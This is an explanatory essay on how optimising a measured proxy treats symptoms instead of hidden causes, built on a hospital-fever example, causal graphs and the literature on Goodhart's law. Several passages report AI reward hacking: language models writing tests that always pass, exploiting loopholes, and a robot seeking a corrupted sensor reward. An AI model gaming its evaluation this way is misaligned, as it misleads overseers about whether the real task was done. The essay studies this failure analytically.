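# Why optimising a measured proxy can treat symptoms and leave hidden causes alone

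## Proxies, targets and causes that nobody measures

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of something they care about more but can't measure as easily. For example, exam marks stand in for learning, and a count of smiles might stand in for happiness. Many proxies are effects of what matters rather than causes of it, so a proxy can be very informative and still be a poor thing to act on. A person, institution or computer program that tries to improve such a proxy may succeed without changing the underlying condition, much as a drug can relieve a symptom without treating the disease.

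An automated system running a hospital ward for patients with bacterial infections might earn a reward each time a patient's temperature reading falls. It could give an antibiotic, which kills the bacteria so that the fever subsides. It could give paracetamol (acetaminophen), which lowers the fever while the infection continues. It could also cool the thermometer. All three lower the reading, so a reward that depends only on the reading does not distinguish between them.

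If the ward's designers want patients to survive, survival is the *target*, the outcome they want to improve. The temperature reading is the *proxy*, the measured quantity that the system tries to improve instead. The system is an *optimiser* because it compares possible actions and settles on those that score highest. A manager with a quota can also be an optimiser, as can a blind process of trial and error. The infection is the *hidden cause*. It produces both the fever and the danger to life, and the system has no instrument to measure it. (If the designers had asked only for the infection to clear, the hidden cause would itself be the target.) A *symptom* is a measurable effect of the hidden cause that has little or no influence on the target. A *cause action*, such as giving the antibiotic, changes the proxy by changing the hidden cause. A *symptom action*, such as giving paracetamol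 or cooling the thermometer, changes the proxy without affecting the hidden cause.

### What lowering a fever does

Whether real fever meets this definition of a symptom depends on the evidence. *Fever in Sepsis Revisited* (Tilanus and Villamil, 2025) reviews what doctors know about fever in sepsis, the life-threatening reaction that an infection can set off. When immune cells meet molecules from the invading microbes, they release signalling substances, chiefly prostaglandin E2. These raise the temperature set point in the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that works as the body's thermostat, and the body warms to the new setting. The bacteria start this chain, and paracetamol and ibuprofen act late in it by reducing the production of prostaglandin.

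Tilanus and Villamil report two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) of fever treatment in critically ill patients. Treatment lowered temperature by 0.38 °C in one and 0.41 °C in the other, and neither showed a significant reduction in deaths within 28 days. The 2024 edition of *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* pooled four randomised trials with 1,236 patients and estimated 43 more deaths per 1,000 among treated patients. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48 fewer deaths to 174 more, so the treatment could be either beneficial or harmful. The guidelines suggest not treating fever in sepsis, but grade that advice as weak. A fall of 0.4 °C is small, so although these trials are a fair test of the usual treatment, they reveal little about what a large fall in temperature would do.

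Temperature may not be a pure symptom. Heat in the fever range slows the growth of many bacteria and speeds up several immune responses, so lowering it might do harm. But fever also raises oxygen consumption, by roughly 10% per degree according to *Permissive versus restrictive temperature thresholds in critically ill children with fever*, and a critically ill patient may not have oxygen to spare. Tilanus and Villamil also describe a randomised trial in which Schortgen and colleagues cooled patients in septic shock to normal temperature for 48 hours and saw fewer deaths over 14 days. A later trial cooled patients below normal temperature. According to *Let fever do its job*, its investigators stopped after 436 of a planned 560 patients because an interim analysis pointed to more deaths in the cooled group. Temperature probably has some influence on survival in both directions, and over the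 range where doctors usually treat it, the two effects may roughly cancel or the trials may have been too small to detect a net effect.

The choice of target matters here too. *Permissive versus restrictive temperature thresholds* quotes advice from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence against giving feverish children these drugs "with the sole aim of reducing body temperature". That leaves room for other aims, such as comfort. A feverish patient is often miserable, and paracetamol may be the right treatment for that.

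### Seeing and doing

Hospital records alone would give a different picture from the trials. Tilanus and Villamil cite a retrospective study of 218 patients with gram-negative bacteria in the blood, in which those with a high fever died significantly less often than those with a normal temperature. They also cite other studies with similar results. The records can't show whether the heat helped or whether patients in better general health were more able both to mount a fever and to survive, in which case the fever did nothing. The second explanation is an example of *confounding*, in which a common cause produces an association between two variables without either acting on the other.

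Causal graphs are a way of writing the difference down. Fronsdal (2024), in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, gives the standard definition: a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, with no path of arrows leading back to where it started. The direct causes of a variable are its parents, and everything that can be reached from it along the arrows is a descendant. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which determines its value from the values of its parents and a random term. For the ward, leaving aside for the moment any direct effect of heat on survival, the graph is:

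infection → body temperature → reading

infection → survival

Observing a low reading and setting the reading low are different operations on this graph. We learn something about the patient when we observe a reading of 37 °C, because most such readings come from people without an infection. Setting the reading to 37 °C from outside is an *intervention*, written do(reading = 37) in a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard. An intervention replaces the equation that normally determines the variable with a fixed value. On the graph, it removes the arrows that point into that variable and leaves the others unchanged.

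Suppose the ward now also admits patients without infections, and, to use invented numbers, half of its patients are infected. Every infected patient has a reading of 39 °C, and 80% of them survive. Every other patient has a reading of 37 °C, and 99% of them survive, so survival among patients with a reading of 37 °C is 99%. If staff cool the thermometers so that every patient's reading is 37 °C, half the patients still have an infection, and overall survival stays at 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 99% = 89.5%.

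In general, writing S for survival, I for infection and R for the reading, and summing over the possible states i of the infection:

P(S | R = r) = Σ P(S | I = i) × P(I = i | R = r)

P(S | do(R = r)) = Σ P(S | I = i) × P(I = i)

The two lines differ only in the last factor. An observed reading is evidence about the infection, so it shifts the weight from one state of the infection to the other. A reading that somebody has forced is no evidence of anything upstream, and the weights stay where they were. (Both lines rely on a property of the graph: for a patient whose infection status is known, the reading adds no information about survival.)

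### Four places for a proxy

In Fronsdal's diagram, an agent and its environment jointly determine both a proxy and a true goal, and a dotted line with a question mark connects the two. Whether acting on the proxy will affect the true goal depends on what relationship that line stands for. Body temperature, or something close to it, can illustrate each of the four simple possibilities.

The proxy may be a cause of the target (proxy → target), in which case changing the proxy changes the target. In heatstroke, the heat itself injures the organs, so cooling the body improves the patient's chances. The proxy that matters here is body temperature, and the thermometer reading is only an effect of it. Cooling the thermometer alone would not help a patient with heatstroke or sepsis.

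The proxy may also be a step between the action and the target (action → proxy → target). An antibiotic reduces the number of bacteria in the blood, which makes survival more likely. A system that used the bacterial count as its proxy would help its patients, as long as its drugs affected survival only through the count. A drug that also damaged the kidneys would affect survival in a second way, which the count does not measure. Lowering the count would still make survival more likely, but the kidney damage could cancel or outweigh that benefit.

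Where the proxy is an effect of the target (target → proxy), changing the proxy does not change the target. The ward has this problem if its designers ask for the infection to clear but reward a lower temperature. In Fronsdal's example, an artificial intelligence (AI) system has the goal of making people happy and is measured by counting smiles. Happiness causes smiles, but the system can also get smiles by tickling people against their will, which does not make them happy. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of somebody who carries an umbrella to make it rain. They call this failure *causal Goodhart*, one of the four ways they say proxies can fail. The proxy and target were correlated, but acting on the proxy does not change the target because the correlation did not come from the right causal relationship.

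The last possibility is that proxy and target are two effects of a common cause (proxy ← hidden cause → target). An infection raises a patient's temperature and threatens their survival, and to the extent that temperature does not itself affect survival, lowering it does not help the patient survive. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and who therefore gives marks for the number of questions asked. Curiosity probably leads pupils both to ask questions and to learn more. Marks for questions do not make anyone curious, and Manheim expects them to prompt questions that get in the way of learning, so pupils may learn less as they ask more questions.

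These answers apply to an action that changes the proxy directly. They don't apply to an action that works through the hidden cause. The antibiotic lowers the temperature and saves the patient, although temperature is an effect in both of the last two graphs. A proxy that is only an effect can therefore serve an optimiser well if all the optimiser's available actions go through the cause. Real proxies also tend to have more than one role. Temperature, for example, may be mainly a consequence of infection but also have a small influence on survival. Proxy and target can be strongly correlated in all four graphs, so the strength of the correlation doesn't show which graph is right.

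### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statements about failing proxies came from economics and social science, and they are older than most of this vocabulary. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets, which were growth rates for some measure of the money supply. These targets were proxies, because the banks' aim was to control inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person blog post apparently in the words of the British economist Charles Goodhart, recounts what followed. Each country picked the monetary measure whose past relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation, had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked.

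Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976 and identifies his paper as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law". Goodhart (1984) later reprinted it under its original title, *Problems of Monetary Management*. The blog post calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It suggests that the regularity collapses because people change their behaviour once they have an incentive to meet the number, and because the authorities who set the number like to be able to report success.

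The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion, and Manheim thinks he probably did so first. In the 1970s, Campbell argued that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a social indicator, such as a crime rate or test score, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to gains in pupils' test scores. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell still thought tests could measure achievement well where teachers were aiming at general competence, which is close to saying that a score is informative when it results from learning.

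The wording that most people now know is usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and to *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (The word "target" there again means the number that people pursue, which is the proxy.)

None of these three formulations specifies which causal structure is at fault. Goodhart's leaves open whether the money supply drove incomes, followed them, or moved with them for another reason, each of which would call for a different remedy. Strathern's, taken literally, is too broad. Lowering body temperature is the right goal in heatstroke, and temperature remains a good guide to the danger as the doctor brings it down. The usual explanation, based on incentives, is too narrow in one respect, because a proxy can fail without anyone responding to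 incentives or cheating. A nurse can give paracetamol in good faith to a patient with an infection and take the temperature correctly an hour later, but a lower reading will not be evidence that the infection has gone.

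## How optimisation comes to favour the symptom

Nobody has to intend this outcome, and an optimiser does not have to be very powerful to reach it. It follows from four premises:

1. At least one available action changes the proxy without changing the hidden cause.
2. The optimiser ranks its actions by how much each one improves the proxy and how much it costs.
3. A symptom action improves the proxy more cheaply, or sooner, than a cause action does.
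4. Nothing that the optimiser measures distinguishes symptom actions from cause actions.

If all four premises hold, the optimiser puts most, and sometimes all, of its effort into symptom actions. The target improves only as far as the remaining effort allows. Any of the premises can be false, and a small constructed example makes it easier to see what changes when one is.

### A constructed example with two actions

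Let U be the severity of a patient's disease before treatment, which nobody observes. A system chooses an amount x of a treatment that acts on the disease and an amount z of a treatment that acts only on the symptom, as paracetamol does for a patient with an infection. H is the harm to the patient, which the designers want to reduce. S is the reading, and e is random measurement error:

H = U − x

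S = U − x − z + e

A unit of either treatment lowers the reading by one unit, but only x lowers the harm. Suppose that treating the disease costs 2x² and treating the symptom costs z²/2, in the same units as the reading. For equal amounts, the disease treatment costs four times as much, and with both treatments each extra bit costs more than the one before. The system minimises:

S + 2x² + z²/2

The optimiser keeps adding each treatment until the next small amount would cost as much as the resulting fall in the reading. The marginal cost of x is 4x and that of z is z, and each lowers the reading by 1 per unit. Setting 4x = 1 and z = 1 gives x = 0.25 and z = 1. The reading falls by 1.25 and harm falls by 0.25, so four-fifths of the apparent improvement is in the reading alone.

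A system that could measure harm, and minimised harm plus the same costs, would also choose x = 0.25, but it would leave z at zero. In this version of the example, then, using a proxy does not reduce treatment of the disease. The ward wastes the 0.5 it spends on the symptom, and its patients look healthier than they are.

The loss is larger when both treatments draw on one budget. The system spends 0.625 in total, and spending the same money only on the disease would have lowered harm by about 0.56. If costs are linear, so that each unit costs the same as the last, the system spends nothing on the disease. Suppose a unit of disease treatment costs 4, a unit of symptom treatment costs 1, and the budget is 4. Spending it all on the disease lowers the reading by one unit, spending it all on the symptom lowers the reading by four, and every mixture falls in between. The system therefore spends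 everything on the symptom, and harm does not fall.

Treating the symptom may also have side effects. If each unit of z adds k units of harm, then H = U − x + kz. With the original rising costs, the system still chooses x = 0.25 and z = 1, because the side effect does not affect the reading. Harm changes by k − 0.25, so patients end up worse off than with no treatment whenever k is above 0.25.

### Ways round the cause

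Fronsdal calls a variable like z, which affects the proxy but not the goal, an *independent cause*. In his example, designers want an AI system to collect diamonds in a simulated environment, but collecting rocks raises the reward just as much.

In a more practical case, *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats unit tests, short programs that check whether parts of a larger program work, as a symptom of good code. Careful programmers tend to write tests, so passing tests are a sign of correct code. A large language model, a program that generates text and code, can write passing tests without doing the careful work usually behind them. Tests are probably also a partial cause of good code, since writing a proper test often exposes a bug that somebody then fixes, but a test that would pass whatever the code did can't expose one.

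The failure does not occur if no symptom action exists. Without z in the constructed example, the system chooses x = 0.25, and the reading and the harm both fall by 0.25. But a proxy that has worked well for years can stop working when the optimiser gains a symptom action or discovers one it already had.

AI systems that use software tools acquire new actions quickly. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) point out that tools also interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and an evaluator may need to check separately whether the system used one tool's output properly as input to another. They prove that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of relevant qualities that an evaluator covers tends towards zero as the number of tools grows. The proof assumes that some fixed fraction of the pairs needs its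 own check. This assumption is an empirical claim about software, which they support mainly with a general observation from systems engineering.

### Other motives

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions to get the highest possible score. This person, a student for example, gets nothing out of learning except marks. The model fits a program whose only objective is a score fairly well, but it fits most students and nurses less well, because they usually care about what the mark or reading stands for as well as wanting it to be good.

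Wang and Huang use a number λ between 0 and 1 to represent how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' own objective, drives behaviour. They suggest estimating it by comparing what a system does with and without evaluation. If the system in the constructed example similarly gives weight λ to the reading and 1 − λ to harm, it chooses x = 0.25, as before, and z = λ. With equal weights, it uses half as much of the symptom treatment as it would if it optimised the reading alone.

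With linear costs and a fixed budget, there is a threshold instead. A unit of money spent on the disease is worth 1/4 to the system, and a unit spent on the symptom is worth λ. The system treats only the disease if λ is below 1/4 and only the symptom if λ is above it. Putting some weight on harm to the patient is therefore not always enough to change what the system does. Here, that weight must exceed three-quarters.

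### Cost, speed and duration

An action on the cause has to work through every step between the cause and the proxy, while an action on the symptom can change the last step alone. This doesn't always make symptoms easier to change than causes, but an optimiser that compares many actions needs only one easy way to change the symptom. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, found that language models which had learned to exploit loopholes could often earn the reward after only a small part of their written reasoning, although the researchers had planted those loopholes themselves.

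Kleinberg and Raghavan work out how the choice between improving and gaming a measure depends on the effort each takes. Suppose a teacher sees only a test mark, and an hour of cheating raises the mark by more than an hour of study. A student who wants the best grade will not study at all. This holds for every grading rule under which a higher mark gives a higher grade, so the teacher can't solve the problem by raising the stakes or making the top grades harder to get.

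A second mark can solve the problem. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, an hour of study adds two units to the test and two to the homework, an hour of cheating adds three to the test only, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework only. Each shortcut raises its own mark faster than study does, but the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying to match an hour of study on both. They prove that in such a case the teacher can always weight the two marks so that the student does best by spending all the time on study. If cheating and copying each added five units an hour, 24 minutes of each would match the hour of study with 12 minutes to spare, and no weights would work.

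The teacher in this example never observes how students spend their time. Studying is still the best strategy because it raises both marks, which neither shortcut does. Measuring a second symptom of the same hidden cause can help in other cases too, but only if no shortcut improves both symptoms. Here, a student could get high marks without studying by paying somebody else to sit the test and do the homework.

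In the constructed example with rising costs, separate costs alone did not reduce treatment of the disease, but an early reading does. If the system takes its reading when only a fifth of the disease treatment's effect has arrived, it gains 0.2 per unit of x and chooses x = 0.05, four-fifths less than before. Harm eventually falls by 0.05 instead of 0.25.

Duration, by contrast, usually favours the cure, because a cure keeps the reading low afterwards, while a treatment that only suppresses the symptom has to be repeated. If curing the disease costs 4 once and suppressing the symptom costs 1 a day, the cure is cheaper over any period longer than four days. An optimiser that adds up its costs and readings over a month would choose the cure without ever measuring the disease. The failure does not occur when acting on the cause is the cheaper way to improve the proxy over the scoring period,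 and designers can sometimes make it so by lengthening that period.

### What the measurements can distinguish

With a blood test for the disease, the ward's system could tell its two treatments apart. But recording the result in the patient's file would not change how the system ranks them unless the result also counted towards its score.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show how badly a system can go wrong without such a measurement. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. One of their examples is a household robot that observes the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot has no more reason to distrust this reward than the reward it gets for baking cakes.

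Everitt and colleagues prove that, if any true reward and any sensor error are possible, every situation has a counterpart in which the true rewards are reversed but the robot observes the same rewards. The best states in one are the worst in the other, so a strategy that does well in one does badly in the other. The researchers measure a strategy by its shortfall, the true reward it loses compared with a robot that knows the whole situation. In the worst case, every strategy has a shortfall at least half as large as that of the worst strategy.

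This theorem covers every conceivable sensor error, but designers can usually rule most of them out. If they know that the sensor works properly in the laboratory, or that only a few states can corrupt it, the robot can reason from that knowledge. Everitt and colleagues obtain their positive results by making assumptions of this kind or by giving the agent richer data. The theorem still shows that a cleverer optimiser can't solve the problem without such assumptions or data.

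Wang and Huang make a stronger claim about ordinary evaluation. They prove that a system with limited resources puts too little effort into any quality its evaluation does not cover. They conclude that reward hacking, or scoring well through a gap in the evaluation without doing the intended task, is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their work builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about how employees shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. Whether an uncovered quality gets less effort or none depends on how steeply returns diminish, and the same factor separates the rising costs from the linear ones in the constructed example.

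The claim that this is "inevitable" depends on the model's assumption that each quality takes its own separate effort, so work on a measured quality never improves an unmeasured one. Treating a disease does not fit this assumption, because the same treatment lowers both the reading and the harm. Neither does studying for a test, which can also help with homework. The theorem is a good guide where qualities compete for effort, as speed and readability may do in computer code, but it does not show that every unmeasured quality must suffer.

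Designers often rely on correlation to decide whether a proxy is good enough. In the constructed example, let U vary between patients with variance 1, and let the measurement error be independent of U with variance 0.25. Before any treatment, the correlation between the reading and the harm is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. If every patient then receives x = 0.25 and z = 1, the correlation stays the same, because subtracting the same amount from every reading does not change which patients have high readings.

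An estimate from the old records would still overstate the improvement fourfold. In those records, a difference of one unit in the reading goes with an average difference of 0.8 in harm, so someone using this figure would expect harm to fall by 1 when the reading falls by 1.25. Harm actually falls by 0.25. The correlation between the reading and harm drops only when patients receive different amounts of the symptom treatment. If z varies independently of everything else with variance 1, the variance of the reading rises to 2.25 and the correlation falls to 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which many people would still accept in a proxy.

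*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a proxy under the interventions it will guide, because a positive correlation with the target is not enough. It also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always make the target worse.

### Two models and one set of records

More records of the same kind would not settle the matter, and another constructed example shows why. Suppose that a hospital has perfect records for millions of patients. S = 1 means that a patient has a certain sign, such as an abnormal reading, and Y = 1 means that the patient later suffers a complication. Half the patients have the sign. Of those with it, 80% suffer the complication, and of those without it, 20% do:

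P(S = 1) = 0.5

P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = 0.8

P(Y = 1 | S = 0) = 0.2

One model that fits these records is S → Y, in which the sign itself causes complications. If doctors remove the sign from everybody, everybody has the risk of a patient without it, and the complication rate falls from 50% to 20%:

P(Y = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.2

Another model that fits is S ← U → Y. A hidden disease U affects half the patients, the sign copies it exactly, so that S = U, and the disease causes complications in 80% of those who have it. The other patients have a 20% risk. Removing the sign leaves everybody's disease as it was:

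P(Y = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Both models predict the same records: 40% of patients have the sign and the complication, 40% have neither, 10% have only the sign and 10% have only the complication. Records from a hundred times as many patients would make these percentages more precise but would not help distinguish the models. In causal inference terms, the records do not *identify* the effect of removing the sign, meaning that nobody can calculate it from them without further assumptions.

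To decide between the models, we would need to know the complication rate, q, among patients who have the disease but not the sign. If the sign always copies the disease, the records contain no such patients, so they fit any value of q. Removing the sign from everybody would give a complication rate of 0.1 + 0.5q. If q is 0.2, the sign does all the damage, and removing it reduces complications as much as curing the disease would. If q is 0.8, removing the sign doesn't change the complication rate. If the sign is part of the body's defence against the disease, q could be higher than 0.8, and removing the sign would then raise the complication rate, up to a maximum of 60%.

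An optimiser that tries out its own actions has better data than a hospital archive in one respect, because its data come from interventions. But if it records only S after each action, it learns how its actions affect S and nothing about Y. An experiment that also records Y can identify the effect on Y because, as Weinberger (2025) explains in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, an experimental intervention changes the causal structure so that confounders no longer influence the variable the experimenter sets.

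### Matching instead of correlation

The talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a different test for a proxy, or "surrogate metric". The speaker was probably Naftali Weinberger, a philosopher in Munich. The programme of ICML's 2026 workshop *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* lists him as an invited speaker, and the talk uses the main example from his 2025 paper.

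That example is the Watt governor, a device that regulated the speed of steam engines. The engine turns a spindle from which two balls hang on arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and let in more steam. Weinberger points out that the engine settles at a slightly lower speed when it has more work to do, although most descriptions say that the governor keeps the speed constant. The speed stops changing only when the turning force from the steam equals the opposing force from the load, so the governor matches the supply of steam to the load. Weinberger contrasts this *matching* with *fixing* a quantity at a set value. Fixing the speed from outside would stop the governor from working, because the valve would no longer respond to the load.

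The talk applies the same idea to proxies. Optimising a proxy is useful only as long as improvements in the proxy match improvements in the target. On this view, the correlation between the two is the wrong thing to look at. In the example with x and z, harm falls by one unit for each unit that the disease treatment takes off the reading. The symptom treatment lowers the reading without reducing harm. For the combination that the system chooses, harm falls by only 0.2 for each unit that the reading falls, although the correlation is 0.89 throughout.

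Fronsdal's measure of agreement between a proxy and a goal also compares changes. It is the cosine of the angle between the direction an optimiser moves in and the direction that would improve the goal fastest, so 1 means full agreement and 0 means none. In the example, a system that ignored costs would increase x and z equally. This direction is 45 degrees from the one that lowers harm fastest, so the cosine would be 0.71. If the system accounts for costs, it uses four times as much z as x, and the cosine falls to 0.24.

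The reading and the harm can also match for a while and then stop matching. Suppose that treating the disease is cheaper than treating the symptom, but the disease treatment has a maximum safe dose. At first the system lowers the reading by treating the disease, and harm falls by the same amount. Once it reaches the maximum dose, it can lower the reading further only by treating the symptom, and harm stops falling. A trial that ended before then would have found a perfect match.

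This criterion is better than correlation but harder to apply, because somebody has to find out how the target changes. With the governor, a mismatch between steam and load changes the engine's speed, which moves the valve. On the ward, however, if the reading falls but the disease remains, nothing the system measures will change as a result, so it has no error to correct.

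## How this failure differs from other failures of proxies

A thermometer reading can also mislead the ward's staff for reasons unrelated to treating symptoms. The thermometer might be inaccurate, or a patient who wants to go home might suck an ice cube before the nurse arrives. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures of proxies into four kinds, building on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Causal Goodhart is one of the four, and you can tell it from the others by asking what would fix the problem.

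### Four kinds of failure and their remedies

*Regressional Goodhart* is caused by noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, the cases with the highest proxy values tend to have errors that raise the proxy as well as high goal values, so they are usually worse than they look. In the example from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the best player is only 6 ft 3 in, and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good. On the ward, patients with the lowest readings are on average slightly sicker than their readings suggest. A more accurate thermometer reduces the problem. Even without one, the option with the best proxy value is still the best choice, and a second measurement with independent error gives a fair estimate of its true value.

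*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down outside it. For a feverish patient, a fall from 39 °C to 37 °C is usually good news, but a further fall to 33 °C is not. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. Somebody may have fitted a formula that is too simple but had only small errors in the observed range, or a different process may take over beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. The remedy is to stop before the extremes or to collect data there.

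In *adversarial Goodhart*, somebody with different aims exploits the measure, as the patient with the ice cube does, or as an aspiring professional basketball player might by lying about their height. Keeping the measure secret can help, although Garrabrant doubts that this would work against a superintelligent adversary. Adversarial Goodhart overlaps with causal Goodhart. In the story of the cobra bounty, which may not be true, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In Manheim and Garrabrant's explanation of such cases, an agent finds a cause of the measure that the regulator overlooked and changes it.

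In the basketball example of *causal Goodhart*, somebody who wants to be taller takes up basketball. Giving paracetamol for an infection is the same mistake, and none of the remedies above corrects it. In the constructed example from the previous section, a perfect thermometer would raise the correlation between reading and harm before treatment from 0.89 to 1. But the system would still choose the same amounts of both treatments, and somebody relying on the old records would overestimate the improvement fivefold instead of fourfold. Holding back doesn't help either, because a system that put half as much weight on the reading would use half as much of each treatment, in the same proportions. Secrecy doesn't help when a nurse gives paracetamol in good faith. Removing the symptom action does help, as does scoring something that the action can't change.

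Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three subtypes, and the ward's three ways of lowering a reading correspond to them:

- Cooling the thermometer is *metric manipulation*, in which somebody sets the measure directly. Their example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades.
- Giving paracetamol is an *intermediary intervention* if the goal is to clear the infection, because body temperature lies on the path from the infection to the reading.
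- Giving an antibiotic is a *shared cause intervention*, because the infection causes both the high reading and the danger to life.

Antibiotics are on the list of failures, even though they cure the patient, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. Once antibiotics have cleared every infection, differences in temperature no longer show which patients are in danger, even though all of them are better off. A collapse in the correlation therefore doesn't prove failure, just as the steady 0.89 in the constructed example didn't prove success. If causal Goodhart means that acting on the proxy fails to move the target, only the thermometer and paracetamol cases qualify.

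### Selecting and intervening

*Goodhart Taxonomy* offers a test for causal Goodhart, which is whether the failure disappears when you select cases that already have a good proxy value instead of producing that value yourself. The ward in the first section fits this description, since nearly all patients whose readings are already normal survive, but forcing every reading to normal saves nobody. Garrabrant adds that choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs avoids causal Goodhart, since the choice doesn't affect how they perform. He could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, because most AI at the time did not act in environments where it would matter.

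However, the test depends on what one is selecting among. Suppose a hospital tries a thousand treatment plans and keeps the one that gives the lowest average reading. The hospital is only selecting, but each plan is an intervention, and the winner will probably include a lot of paracetamol. Programs that learn by trial and error work in much the same way.

This is one reason why people disagree about whether causal Goodhart is a separate kind. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, redescribes regressional Goodhart as a case where an action affects the measure directly as well as through the target. On this account, the direct route is what Garrabrant calls noise. This describes a plan that combines an antibiotic with paracetamol well, so much of what looks like causal Goodhart becomes regressional. Only errors about structure, such as choosing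 an action that doesn't affect the target, still count as causal. Manheim and Garrabrant draw the boundary between selecting and intervening. An overlooked extra cause of the measure only adds noise if the regulator selects, but can produce causal Goodhart if the regulator intervenes.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law, because a noisy measure that is as informative at the top of its range as elsewhere is still a good measure. Manheim's reply refers the critic to the 2018 paper and his later work but does not settle the point.

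It is more useful to distinguish symptom treatment from random measurement error than to merge them, although they are alike algebraically. Suppose a plan lowers the reading by x + z, where x comes from treating the cause and z from treating symptoms. If the hospital selects on the total, z behaves just like noise added to x. But a better instrument removes random error and leaves z unchanged. With ordinary noise, the best-looking plan is also still the best bet, whereas a plan that mostly treats symptoms can be the worst one for the patient if it has side effects or uses up money for the cure. Noise can also make the best-looking plan a poor choice, but only if very large errors are common enough.

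### How common large errors are

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They assume at first that ξ is independent of G. They keep only the fraction α of cases with the highest M and work out what happens to the goal as α shrinks. The result depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly very large discrepancies become rare.

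If G and ξ both follow normal distributions, very large discrepancies are extremely rare. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between M and G among the selected cases falls towards zero very slowly, and the average goal keeps rising. If the goal has a maximum and ξ follows an exponential distribution, the average goal levels off and further selection is useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the *weak* form of Goodhart's law. In the *strong* form, further selection does harm. This can happen when the goal has a maximum and ξ follows a power law, under which enormous discrepancies are rare but not negligible. The average goal then rises at first, but later falls sharply to where it would have been with no selection.

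When the discrepancy follows a power law, nearly every case at the very top is there because its discrepancy is huge, whatever its goal value. A case with a lower goal value needs a larger discrepancy to pass the threshold, and the expected overshoot grows with the discrepancy needed. Among the cases that pass, those with low goal values therefore tend to have the highest measures, which makes the correlation between goal and measure negative.

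El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the discrepancy between a proxy and its goal has a thick tail, selecting a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the original correlation between the two. By this estimate, the smallest safe selection at a correlation of 0.99 is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if the goal has a thicker tail than the discrepancy, the proxy becomes more accurate as selection gets stricter.

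This result describes the hospital with a thousand plans quite well. G is the amount of disease treatment in a plan, and ξ is the amount of symptom treatment. If disease treatment has a maximum safe dose and a few plans contain enormous amounts of symptom treatment, mild selection on the reading favours plans that treat the disease. Severe selection favours the few extreme plans, whose disease treatment is only average. The result doesn't cover where the heavy tail of ξ comes from, which depends on the symptom actions available. It also concerns cases that happen to have a high M, and doesn't cover cases where somebody has set M directly. For example, cooling a thermometer sets the reading but does nothing for the patient, however thin the tails are.

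El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users' tastes drift towards whatever it has shown them. The measure used to choose the algorithm's settings had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but it underestimated this drift. Out of 100,000 settings, the best achieved a goal score of 56,539, while the one that scored highest on the measure achieved a goal score of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive, not compelling, evidence about real systems, but it shows how a test on fixed data can miss the algorithm's effect on its users.

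Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and change some of the definitions. In the new *benign* case, the correlation vanishes under selection but the goal still rises towards its maximum. In the *weak* case, the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the *strong* case it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang called the power-law example above strong, but it is only weak under the new definitions.

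When goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that selecting cases with M above a high threshold m gives an average goal of about:

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

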